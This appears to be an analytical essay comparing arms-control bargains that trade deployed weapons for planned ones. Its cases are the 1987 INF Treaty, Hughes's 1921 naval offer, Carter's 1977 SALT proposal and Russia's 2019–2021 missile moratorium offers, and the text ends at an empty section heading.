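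By 1987, Moscow was no longer exchanging deployed weapons for planned ones. The first American missiles had reached Europe in November 1983, and about 118 were ready for use by the end of March 1985, with more arriving under a schedule that ran to 1988. Each intermediate-range missile the United States gave up was a real one that Soviet inspectors could watch being cut up. Brezhnev's complaint to Brandt that NATO would not have to destroy a single missile no longer applied.

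By 1987, Soviet leaders could no longer hope that protests would rid them of the American missiles. The West German parliament had voted to accept the missiles, which were now in place, so Moscow had to offer something in exchange for their removal.

The treaty was also less unequal in military terms than in missile numbers. Only the American missiles threatened the other superpower's heartland, and many Soviet officers supported the treaty for that reason, despite their anger over the SS-23. Some Americans thought Moscow had got the better deal. Richard Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, objected that the treaty removed nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviet Union with a large advantage in conventional forces.

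### Deployment and its limits as an explanation

In 1992, George Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, explained the treaty by claiming, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner quotes him in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* to disagree with him, and notes that some historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, have argued similarly to Bush. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history similarly credits American persistence and the solidarity of the allies.

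There is good evidence that the American deployments helped change the Soviet position. Every Soviet proposal between 1981 and 1983 would have left NATO with no new missiles. In September 1986, with the American missiles arriving on schedule, Soviet negotiators accepted for the first time that the two sides should have equal numbers of warheads on these weapons. Early the next month, while preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists such as Jack Matlock, the ambassador in Moscow, thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack, but Savranskaya and Blanton write that Soviet officials never believed them. Gorbachev made the remark in private and before his largest concessions, so it deserves more weight than later memoirs. However, he was trying to persuade the officials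 he was talking to to make concessions, so he had some reason to exaggerate.

In 1982, Moscow turned down the "walk in the woods" deal, which would have cancelled the planned Pershing II and let Moscow keep some of its SS-20s. In 1987, with the Pershing II deployed, Moscow gave up all of its SS-20s, and much else, to have it removed.

But the timing suggests that deployment alone was not enough. The Soviet Union first responded by building more SS-20 bases. In the year after it walked out of the talks, it began work on more than ten, the most in any year since it first deployed the missile. In June 1984 it proposed new negotiations, but on weapons in space. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, both led the country while Pershing IIs were arriving in West Germany, and neither offered anything like zero. Gorbachev took office sixteen months after the first American missiles arrived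 and accepted worldwide zero more than two years after that.

Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and made Moscow harden its position. Gorbachev and his aide Chernyaev also denied that American military power had intimidated them. Men who had made large concessions would prefer to say that nobody forced them, but Soviet behaviour in 1984 is consistent with Dobrynin's account.

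The argument continues. In a review of William Inboden's admiring book about Reagan, *The Peacemaker*, The New Republic agreed that the president had done much to end the Cold War but thought he was a very different kind of peacemaker from the one Inboden describes.

### A different view of the threat

Deployment cannot explain why Moscow dropped its demand about British and French forces. Both countries were modernising their arsenals throughout these years, which by Moscow's reasoning in 1981 should have made it more insistent. As late as mid-1986, Soviet negotiators said Moscow would not ratify a treaty unless Britain and France promised not to add weapons. That September they abandoned the condition, and in the days before Reykjavik a Foreign Ministry spokesman said so publicly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Both Sides Look to Reykjavik for Arms Progress*. Gorbachev's answer to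 Sokolov the following February explains the change. He had stopped counting the missiles because he no longer thought Britain or France would fire them.

Soviet doubts about nuclear war in Europe predated Gorbachev. Savranskaya and Blanton trace them to General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972. Soviet plans called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that they would advance less than 50 on an irradiated battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die. Nuclear weapons would therefore cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Party doctrine barred anyone from saying openly that such a war was unwinnable, so the planners largely kept their conclusions to themselves.

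These studies predate the SS-20, so it is odd that the Soviet Union deployed the missile at all. Vitaly Kataev, an official in the Central Committee's defence industry department, later told American interviewers that a few party secretaries and the defence minister had decided to deploy it without expert advice, under pressure from the design bureaus and factories. If he was right, Gorbachev was giving up a weapon whose military purpose had been doubtful from the start. That helps explain why many officers accepted losing the SS-20 but not the SS-23, though it does not explain why Moscow gave up the SS-20 in 1987.

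Margaret Thatcher's visit to Moscow at the end of March 1987 may have made some difference. She told Gorbachev that Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans, who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He brought this up several times at the Politburo, including during a debate about conventional forces on 8 May. *Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987*, written by Gorbachev's aide, records the discussion of whether to admit that the Warsaw Pact had more troops in central Europe than NATO. "We were cunning for 13 years, and we have to admit it now," the notes read. Akhromeyev agreed that they should state the imbalance openly.

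Brezhnev had argued against the zero option partly by claiming that the two sides were already equal, a position that allowed him to accept only equal cuts. Once the Politburo was willing to admit that it had more of some weapons, it could defend giving up more in the missile treaty.

Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Soviet leaders accepted such unequal cuts because they saw the treaty as a first step towards a world without nuclear weapons and a partnership with the United States. This explanation fits Gorbachev well, since he told the Politburo on 17 December that the whole development of relations with Washington had depended on settling this question. It fits his colleagues less well, at least in February, when Ligachev and Dobrynin talked mainly about public opinion and propaganda.

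### Money, timing and public opinion

The Soviet economy gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want to end the arms race. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that material pressures, which grew as the structure of world production changed, influenced Soviet foreign policy in the 1980s much more than scholars had thought. After Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986, Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the country could not revive until it was free of the burden of the arms race. According to the commentary on the May 1987 notes at World History Commons, a teaching site for historians, Gorbachev suspected the West of wanting Moscow to continue its policies until they led to military "exhaustion".

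But the treaty itself saved little money. The Soviet Union had already paid for its SS-20s and SS-23s, and now had to pay to destroy them and host inspectors. Nobody mentions the missiles' cost in the notes of the February meeting. Economic strain better explains why Gorbachev hoped for the next steps, a treaty halving strategic weapons and some limit on SDI, which might have spared him future spending. An American assessment in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* similarly described his aim as relief from competition that would help him modernise at home. According to the same assessment, Soviet military planners saw almost no chance that arms control would eliminate a whole class of weapons.

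That hope for a second treaty best explains the timing. From October 1986 to February 1987 Gorbachev used the missiles to press Washington over SDI, but got nothing. Yakovlev told him in a memorandum that the pressure was working against him, because it was using up the time Reagan had left to sign any agreement. The Politburo untied the package the day after he wrote it, separating the missiles from SDI. The documentary support for this explanation is unusually direct, although the National Security Archive suspects that Gorbachev and a few others had decided before the meeting began. Soviet fear of SDI was also fading by then, which made it easier to drop the link.

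But the failure of linkage explains only why Gorbachev signed a separate missile treaty and when. He could have separated the missiles from the package and then bargained for better terms on them. Instead he offered to give up more, adding the SS-23s in April and the missiles in Asia in July.

In the early 1980s the peace movements gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, but later their arguments helped move Moscow towards an agreement. History News Network quotes Gorbachev as saying that his new thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow early in 1987 that progress on arms control should not wait for agreement on SDI. The American writer Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with breaking the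 deadlock. Savranskaya and Blanton give more weight to Yakovlev and others inside the government, and the memorandum of 25 February supports their view.

Even so, the men who made the decision had European opinion in mind. Shevardnadze told the Politburo that they had to "compensate with something" for the nuclear test, and Gorbachev called untying the package "our response to public opinion". Western voters had failed to stop the missiles in 1983, but by 1987 the Soviet government wanted their approval enough to make concessions for it.

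### The 1981 offer in the light of 1987

Moscow scrapped its SS-20s in return for the removal of missiles already deployed in West Germany, Britain and other NATO countries. The treaty therefore did not disprove the claim by Reagan's critics that Moscow would never scrap them in return for missiles that did not exist. The outcome was also consistent with the warning in the Defense Department paper of November 1981 that Moscow would not trade for "paper airplanes".

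The case also does not show whether Gorbachev would have accepted Reagan's terms if the Pershing II had still been only a planned weapon. Brezhnev and Andropov faced that choice and refused. Gorbachev, who thought very differently about war with the West, came to power after the missiles had arrived. Since both the leadership and the status of the missiles had changed by the time Moscow accepted, this one case is not enough to separate their effects.

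The shorter-range missiles come closest to a test of whether a state will trade deployed weapons for planned ones. The Soviet Union gave up deployed missiles in that class and got little existing hardware in return. It destroyed 957 missiles, some of them nearly new, while the United States destroyed 169 old Pershing 1as, none of which was deployed, and gave up the right to match the Soviet force. In April, Gorbachev had tried to persuade Shultz that this right had no value if the Soviet Union was going to eliminate its own missiles, but he later agreed to the exchange anyway.

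Gorbachev had some reason to include the SS-23. The Pentagon could have converted Pershing IIs it already owned into shorter-range missiles much faster than it could have designed a new weapon, and General Chervov's request at the lunch in Geneva shows that Soviet officers took this possibility seriously. Gorbachev also wanted the larger agreement, and Shultz would not accept one that left out the SS-23.

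So a government can accept a trade of this kind when the planned weapon could be fielded soon and the trade is a small part of a bargain it wants for other reasons. The people in charge of the deployed weapons may still need persuading. On 29 December 1987, three weeks after the signing, party members in the General Staff's treaty department met to complain about the concessions and how their leaders had made them, and Akhromeyev had to go and talk to them.

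## Two earlier American offers: warships in 1921 and heavy missiles in 1977

American governments had offered to give up unfinished or unbuilt weapons at least twice before Reagan's zero option. In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap fifteen warships that American yards were still building, and within three months he had a treaty. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter offered to halt work on a planned missile if the Soviet Union scrapped about half of its largest missiles, but Brezhnev rejected the offer within two days.

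### The ships on Hughes's list

Hughes made his offer on 12 November 1921, at the opening of a conference in Washington. Britain, Japan and the United States were all planning new capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. Hughes told the delegates that one building programme always led to another and that the only way out was "to end it now". He proposed that the three countries abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many of their older ones, and start no more for at least ten years. The figures below come from the speech and the detailed plan, which *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out country by country.

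| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older ships to scrap | 15 | 19 | 10 |
| New ships, launched but unfinished | 2 | none | 1 |
| New ships on the slipways | 13 | none | 4 |
| New ships not yet begun | none | 4 | 10 |
| Tonnage of older ships | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| Tonnage of new ships when complete | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Ships kept | 18 | 22 | 10 |

(The Japanese tonnage leaves out eight of the ten ships not yet begun. For the other two, Japan had already assembled some material. Britain had already scrapped some of its 19 older ships.)

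An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times said that the three navies would destroy 66 ships, totalling 1,878,043 tons. The plan's tonnages add up to exactly that total, but its ship counts add up to 70. The number 66 evidently leaves out the four British ships whose construction had not started, although the tonnage includes them. Dickinson College's *washington naval conference* (2020) mistakenly counts those four among the 66.

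Almost three-quarters of the American tonnage on the list was unfinished, while about 70 per cent of the British tonnage was in ships already built. Hughes was therefore proposing something like the trade that Brezhnev refused sixty years later, at least between those two countries. Britain would scrap nearly twice as much existing tonnage as the United States, and the United States would stop building ships that would have surpassed the British fleet.

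### What an unfinished battleship was worth

The fifteen American ships belonged to a programme of sixteen that dated from 1916, of which only one ship was complete. Hughes said the government had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen and that some were 60 to over 80 per cent built.

That money was gone whatever the conference decided, but because of the work it had paid for, the United States could finish a ship that was 80 per cent complete fairly soon and for a fraction of its full price. The fifteen ships would have totalled 618,000 tons when finished, more than the 500,650 tons of all the ships Hughes proposed to keep. They would also have been much bigger, averaging about 41,000 tons each against 28,000. The British and Japanese admirals therefore had good reason to give something up to get rid of them.

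A shipyard cannot easily hide a battleship, so other governments could see roughly how far the work had gone and whether the Americans broke up the hulls. A new hull would take years to build. Hughes also tried to stop countries from getting around the limits by stockpiling parts. Under his plan, no country could make sections of hulls, engines or guns for a new capital ship before it had authorised the ship as a replacement for an old one, and each government would tell the others when it laid down, completed or scrapped a ship. He did not try to limit naval aircraft, because countries could too easily adapt commercial ones.

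Hughes also had a rule for valuing unfinished ships. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, which appears in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that the Americans had taken each navy's existing strength and added "the extent of construction already effected". A half-built ship presumably counted for half its tonnage, and a ship not yet begun for nothing. By this method, he wrote, the ratio of American to Japanese strength was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, but he had proposed 10 to 6 "to be very liberal".

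The rule favoured the United States. The tonnages in Hughes's plan give Japan about 63 per cent of the American total if only finished ships are counted. Admiral Kato, who led the Japanese naval negotiations, asked for slightly more than 60 per cent. He based his claim on Japan's geographical position rather than on this arithmetic, but the ratio still depended heavily on how much the unfinished American ships counted.

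There was some doubt that Congress would pay to finish those hulls. Senator William Borah had campaigned for naval cuts since late 1920, and Congress had endorsed his call for a conference when it passed the navy's budget in 1921. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that Hughes's plan would save the United States hundreds of millions of dollars, and that all three governments faced economic and political trouble at home. So Hughes may have been trading away some ships he would have lost anyway. But the British and Japanese governments could not count on Congress to stop the programme. They also had budget problems of their own, so the same doubt about funding applied to Japan's unbuilt ships.

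### The Mutsu and the treaty

Kato accepted the American plan in principle soon after the speech, but the Japanese would not give up the battleship Mutsu. Hughes had listed her as launched but unfinished, while the Japanese delegation insisted that she was complete and therefore belonged among the ships Japan could keep. According to Dickinson College, the Japanese public had helped pay for her through collections. This made her even harder to give up.

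Japan won the argument over whether the Mutsu was finished, and in return the United States and Britain were each allowed two more modern ships. According to an official statement of 15 December in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes said that the difference in tonnage was small but the difference in efficiency was considerable. With the Mutsu, Japan would have two ships designed after the battle of Jutland in 1916. The United States would therefore finish two battleships that were about 90 per cent complete and scrap two older ones, the North Dakota and the Delaware. This left the American fleet at 18 ships but raised its tonnage from 500,650 to 525,950. Britain, which had only one ship of that generation, the Hood, gained the right to build two more.

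The three countries, along with France and Italy, signed the treaty in February 1922. New Zealand's delegate wrote in an official report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the conference had adopted "the main and essential features" of the American plan, with the changes needed to win everyone's consent. One change was a freeze on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. It made Japan safer from the American and British fleets, which made it easier for the Japanese government to accept the 60 per cent limit.

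Article IX of the treaty, in the text published by San Diego State University, allowed each country to convert two ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers "in order to effect economy". The United States converted two of its battle cruisers, and Japan eventually converted the Akagi and the Kaga, both of which Hughes had listed for scrapping. The treaty set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, although Hughes had proposed one, and the navies later competed in cruisers. But it did stop the race in battleships, as he had intended.

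### Carter's comprehensive proposal

In November 1974, in Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on the outline of a second treaty on strategic weapons, SALT II. Each country could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of these could carry multiple warheads that struck separate targets. The negotiators then could not agree on how to treat American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty.

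Carter took office in January 1977 and wanted deeper cuts. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, brought two proposals to Moscow on 28 March. One was to sign what Ford and Brezhnev had agreed and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later. Carter preferred the other, the "comprehensive proposal". The Soviet record of the meetings, in the University of Maryland's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), contains the full text of both.

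| Limit for each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | Comprehensive proposal, 1977 | SALT II treaty, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers of that kind | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Heavy land-based missiles | no cut | 150 | no increase |
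| New types of land-based missile | some limits | none allowed | one light type |

A heavy missile is one that can lift an unusually large payload, and therefore carry more or bigger warheads. The Soviet Union had two types, the SS-9 and the SS-18 that was replacing it, and the United States had no modern missile of that size. Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, put the Soviet total at 308. A limit of 150 would have meant scrapping 158.

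In exchange the United States would stop developing the MX, a large, accurate missile that it planned to make mobile. Vance had explained the bargain to the Soviet ambassador a week earlier. According to *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (Dobrynin, 1977), Vance argued that, looking to the future, giving up the MX would be "sufficient compensation" for the heavy missiles.

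The proposal would also have barred both countries from improving their existing land-based missiles or deploying mobile ones of intercontinental range. Each could carry out only six tests a year of its land-based missiles and six of its submarine missiles. Both would ban cruise missiles with ranges above 2,500 kilometres. The Backfire bomber would not count towards the Soviet total as long as the Soviet Union never deployed it as a strategic weapon. So Carter was asking the Soviet Union to give up planned weapons as well as deployed ones, and offering to do the same.

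He told reporters that deep cuts "would affect both of us about the same". This was doubtful for the total number of weapons. The United States had about 2,150 launchers and bombers, so it would have had to give up between 150 and 350. Time's *Vance and Gromyko* later reported that the Soviet Union would have to remove about 300 to reach the final limit of 2,250, which implies a force of roughly 2,550. If the Soviet force was about that size in 1977, it would have lost between 550 and 750. Vance admitted to Dobrynin that the Soviet side would feel this cut more, but said that the limit on missiles with multiple warheads would hurt the United States more, because it had deployed many more of them. However, the United States would not have lost any missiles under the separate limit of 550 on land-based missiles of that kind, because it already had about that number.

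### The Soviet refusal

Carter had plenty of warning that the Soviets might reject his proposals. In his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *January–May 1977*, he recalled that a letter from Brezhnev on 25 February had objected harshly to cuts much deeper than the Vladivostok limits. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011), Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Vance before the trip, "This bird won't fly." Dobrynin told him on 21 March that neither proposal offered a real basis for agreement and that the comprehensive one looked worse, and asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange.

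Gromyko spoke first when the talks turned to strategic weapons on 28 March, and he mostly defended the existing agreement. Before Vance had presented either proposal, Gromyko asked whether the Soviet Union should conclude that the next American government would also throw everything they had agreed "into the bin". Once he had the two texts, he promised an official reply later in the talks. But he was unimpressed by the American position on the Backfire, which he did not consider a strategic bomber, and said the Americans wanted "to give us what already belongs to us".

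Gromyko also argued for limiting weapons before they are deployed. Speaking of American cruise missiles, he told Vance that once a weapon is in place, limiting it becomes "many times harder, and sometimes impossible". So Soviet leaders did see value in limits on planned weapons. They badly wanted limits on cruise missiles, but Vance was asking them to make concessions in exchange for limits on another planned American weapon.

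The two men also raised arguments that would dominate the INF talks four years later. Gromyko refused to discuss the SS-20 because it was not a strategic weapon, and complained about American nuclear forces stationed near Soviet territory. Vance said if Gromyko brought up those forces, the United States would bring up Soviet medium-range missiles. The next day they argued about troops in Central Europe, in the same way that Andropov and Reagan would later argue about missiles. Gromyko wanted both sides to make equal cuts, while Vance wanted them to end up with equal numbers and said that equal cuts "would legitimize the inequality".

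Brezhnev answered on the evening of 30 March. Vance had expected him to object to particular numbers and perhaps make a counter-offer. Instead, Vance recalled, Brezhnev called the American position "unconstructive and one-sided" and "harmful to Soviet security", and proposed no alternative. He also rejected the simpler proposal, which would have required much smaller cuts but set no limit on American cruise missiles.

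Gromyko was still objecting when he met Vance in Geneva in May. He said that the Moscow proposals would have benefited "the United States only", according to the State Department. At the end of the meeting Vance suggested splitting the agreement into three parts, but two days later Gromyko called the new American positions "lopsided" too. Later that month Brezhnev said on television that Washington was still seeking unilateral advantage, according to *Brezhnev says U.S. has stalled talks* on Papers Past.

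### What SALT II kept

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It returned to the Vladivostok framework with somewhat lower ceilings. Neither side could add heavy missile launchers, but the Soviet Union could keep its 308. Each side could introduce one new type of light land-based missile, which allowed the MX.

The Press (1978) reported that by July 1978 the United States wanted to keep the option of deploying the MX, the missile it had earlier offered to give up, in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union proposed that neither side introduce any new missile before 1985. Its negotiators still hoped to stop the MX, but without giving up their heavy missiles in return. In the end the United States kept the MX and the Soviet Union kept the heavy missiles it would have lost in Carter's trade.

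The MX was still not in service in January 1986, when Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. If Brezhnev had accepted the trade, the Soviet Union would probably have scrapped 158 of its most powerful missiles years before the United States could have deployed the MX it was giving up.

The two sides compromised on cruise missiles. A protocol to the treaty barred both from deploying ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, but not from testing them. The protocol was due to expire at the end of 1981, two years before NATO planned to deploy its own cruise missiles in Europe.

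The Senate never approved the treaty. Carter asked it to delay in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still said they would observe the limits, and Reagan did not abandon them until 1986. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Carter, in seeking drastic cuts, had chased "the wonderful bird of his dream" and let go of the one in his hand. Dobrynin was not neutral, since he had opposed the proposal from the start, but it did delay the negotiations.

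### Why Hughes succeeded and Carter failed

Hughes offered to give up ships that were already largely built, while Carter offered to give up a missile still in development. Under Hughes's rule, which counted only work already done, the MX would have counted for almost nothing against 158 deployed missiles.

Hughes also offered deeper cuts than Carter did in the forces his country already had. The fifteen older battleships made up about 31 per cent of the finished American tonnage, close to the 35 per cent that Japan would scrap. Carter would have cut American launchers and bombers by 7 to 16 per cent and Soviet ones by roughly 22 to 29 per cent. But the sacrifices did not have to match exactly. Britain scrapped far more old tonnage than the United States did and still signed, perhaps because it would keep the most ships and could stop paying for a race against a richer country.

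The earlier agreement, reached at Vladivostok, made Carter's task harder than Hughes's. Hughes had no naval treaty to undo. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions in favour of limiting arms, so in 1921 the alternative to his plan was an expensive naval race. In 1977 Soviet leaders could compare Carter's terms with those Brezhnev had negotiated in person at Vladivostok, which were better for them. They also thought the Vladivostok agreement covered cruise missiles, while the Americans did not, which helps explain why they rejected both American proposals.

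Publicity may explain some of the difference. Hughes spoke to a packed hall that included members of Congress and about four hundred journalists. According to an eyewitness report at the National Library of New Zealand, the audience rose and cheered when he offered to scrap nearly all of the 1916 programme. Raza (2022) argues that the Harding administration deliberately enlisted the American press and that Hughes used it well at a critical moment. He began with what the United States would give up and listed specific ships, which made it awkward for other governments to refuse in front of taxpayers who wanted smaller navies.

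Carter also made his offer public, describing both proposals at a press conference on 30 March and confirming that he intended to "hang tough". Brezhnev, however, had no voters who might punish him for refusing. Gromyko complained in May that Washington had commented on the talks "with lightning speed". Carter's remarks may have made the next round harder, but they cannot explain the refusal, because Brezhnev had objected to deep cuts in February and Dobrynin had dismissed the actual terms nine days before the press conference.

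A dispute over human rights may have soured the mood. Carter had written to Andrei Sakharov in February, and Brezhnev responded by calling Sakharov a "renegade". When a reporter asked whether this had affected the arms talks, Carter said he had no evidence that it had but could not "certify" that Soviet leaders saw no connection. But Brezhnev had raised human rights at a separate meeting, and the reasons that he, Gromyko and Dobrynin gave for rejecting the proposals were about weapons.

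The American government was slow to take those reasons at face value. On 3 April, Carter said that the Soviets had apparently not been ready for so radical a change (Carter and Vance 1977, *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*). A directive issued after the trip, since published by the National Security Archive, told American negotiators to keep stressing the comprehensive approach and to seek "a more specific Soviet critique".

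When the Americans returned to the Vladivostok framework in later SALT talks, Soviet negotiators accepted a total of 2,250, lower than Brezhnev and Ford had agreed, but they still did not reduce their heavy missiles. According to a State Department record, Gromyko later told Carter that heavy missiles and cruise missiles had been the main obstacles to a treaty. Carter's disregard for the earlier agreement probably explains why Brezhnev refused so abruptly and made no counter-offer. But even without that quarrel, Soviet leaders were unwilling to scrap half their heavy missiles to stop the MX.

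## Russia's missile moratorium offers, 2019–2025

Between 2019 and 2021 Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, offered three times not to deploy Russia's intermediate-range missiles as long as the United States and its allies did not deploy theirs. Hughes and Carter had each asked another country to scrap weapons it already had, but Putin's offers would not have required anyone to scrap anything. NATO refused because it believed that Russia had already deployed such a missile in breach of the 1987 treaty.

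### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges starting at 500 kilometres, conventional as well as nuclear. In 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) reports the finding and calls the violation very serious, "if true". American officials first named the missile publicly in November 2017, when Christopher Ford of the National Security Council identified it as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. NATO calls it the SSC-8.

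The American case rested on two kinds of test taken together. The treaty let a country fly a missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed land launcher if it meant to base that missile elsewhere, for example on ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, from November 2018, Coats said that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. Coats thought Russia had also counted on its work on permitted cruise missiles at the same site as cover.

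The Russian government replied that the 9M729 had a range of less than 500 kilometres, so the treaty did not apply to it. Soviet officers had made a similar claim about the SS-23, based on its tests, although an internal paper listed a longer range for a modified version. The earlier case shows that the distance at which a government tests a missile may reveal little about how far it can fly, though it does not prove that Russia was lying about the 9M729. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, said that many allies had confirmed the American finding from their own intelligence.

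Russia also had its own complaint about the American Aegis Ashore missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. Russian officials said the sites' Mk-41 launchers could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The complaint had some technical basis, since the US Army later built a land-based Tomahawk launcher, the Typhon, around a variant of the Mk-41 (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

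The United States began to withdraw from the treaty in February 2019 and gave Russia six months to comply. Russia refused to destroy the missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August. American officials told allies that year that Russia had deployed four battalions of 9M729s. Stoltenberg said that there were no new American missiles in Europe and that NATO had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles there. He left open whether NATO would deploy conventional ones, which the treaty had also banned. The Pentagon was planning to test one within weeks.

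### Three versions of the offer

Putin's offer changed twice, and the last version came as two draft treaties.

| Offer | What Russia would have kept | What the United States would have forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 2019 | All its 9M729s, wherever they were | New missiles in Europe, Asia or any other region covered by a matching pledge |
| Expanded offer, October 2020 | All its 9M729s, but none in European Russia | New missiles in Europe |
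| Draft treaty with the United States, December 2021 | Missiles anywhere in Russia from which they could not reach American territory | New missiles anywhere outside American territory |
| Draft agreement with NATO, December 2021 | Missiles too far away to reach any NATO country | New missiles within reach of Russia |

In the 2019 version, Russia promised not to deploy missiles in the banned ranges in "any given region" until American-made ones arrived there. Putin wrote to the leaders of several countries that September asking for the same restraint. The pledge did not cover the 9M729, since his government maintained that the missile had never broken the treaty.

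Stoltenberg had already rejected the idea on the day the treaty ended, saying there was "zero credibility" in a moratorium on missiles that Russia was already deploying. His spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, said Putin's letter ignored "the reality on the ground" and that no moratorium would be a real offer until Russia verifiably destroyed the missile (TASS, *Russia’s proposed moratorium on missile deployment ‘not a credible offer,’ says NATO*). But the French foreign ministry said it was "studying" the proposal (The Moscow Times, 2019).

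Putin tried to answer this criticism on 26 October 2020 in *Statement by Vladimir Putin on additional steps to de-escalate the situation* (Putin, 2020). He still insisted that the 9M729 complied fully with the old treaty, but said Russia would "continue not to deploy" it in European Russia if NATO countries kept missiles of the banned ranges out of Europe. He also suggested mutual inspections, in which Russian inspectors could visit the Aegis Ashore sites and NATO inspectors could visit bases in Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that they held no 9M729s.

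This was a real change. *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that Russia was now ready to include the 9M729 in the moratorium. Putin avoided admitting a violation by describing the 9M729 as a weapon whose specifications the two sides could not agree on.

Russia would have had to move missiles only if NATO was right that some were already in European Russia. Putin implied that there were none, in which case Russia would have given up nothing at the time. Inspectors who found no missiles in Kaliningrad could not have shown who was right, because they would not have seen the rest of European Russia. But Putin presented Kaliningrad as an example and invited other suggestions, so NATO could have tested the offer by asking to inspect more sites.

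NATO leaders rejected Russia's proposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in Europe in June 2021. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) says that Russia was still deploying such missiles on the continent and that the proposal would not have stopped it from building up more outside Europe. The second objection resembled the earlier American worry about SS-20s in Soviet Asia, since the 9M729 is also mobile and could be moved into Europe.

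### The draft treaties of December 2021

On 17 December 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Moscow published two draft security agreements. Article 6 of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021) would have barred each country from deploying ground-launched intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles outside its own territory, or in any part of that territory from which they could hit the other country.

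The rule applied equally to both countries but affected them very differently. The United States needs bases in allied countries to put missiles of this range within reach of most of Russia. Russia can reach much of Europe from its own soil, and only missiles in its far east would have been close enough to American territory to break the rule. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, wrote in a Brookings commentary (2021) that the article would effectively ban American missiles from Europe while leaving Russia free to deploy its own against NATO countries.

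The draft agreement with NATO was more balanced. Its Article 5 would have kept each side's missiles out of any area from which they could reach the other's territory, so Russia would have had to pull its missiles back from Europe. Pifer thought this might deserve "a second look" if Russia confirmed that it covered the 9M729 and accepted proper verification. Without the first condition, Russia could have claimed again that the 9M729 fell outside the limit. The second was needed because neither missile article mentioned the inspections Putin had offered a year earlier.

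The missile terms were a small part of the drafts, which also demanded that NATO admit no new members and withdraw the forces it had sent to eastern Europe since May 1997. Pifer suspected that the Kremlin might want a rejection to use as a pretext for attacking Ukraine. Critics had similarly suspected Reagan's officials of wanting the Soviets to refuse the zero option, so that the United States could deploy its missiles.

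Stoltenberg publicly gave the same answer as before, objecting that Russia was proposing "a ban on something they actually have already started to deploy" (Reuters, *NATO denies Russia's allegations of deploying missiles*, The Daily Star). The United States was more willing to bargain in private. Its confidential reply of January 2022 leaked to the Spanish newspaper El País and is translated in MEMRI's *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022). In it, Washington said it was ready to start talks on controlling these missiles and their launchers. It would also discuss ways of showing that there were no Tomahawks at the Aegis Ashore sites, if Russia offered similar openness at two missile bases.

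The United States wanted to choose those two bases itself. This would have dealt with the main weakness of the Kaliningrad offer, under which Russia chose where inspectors would look. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February, and the United States withdrew from the talks where the two governments would have discussed the idea.

### Why NATO would not accept a freeze

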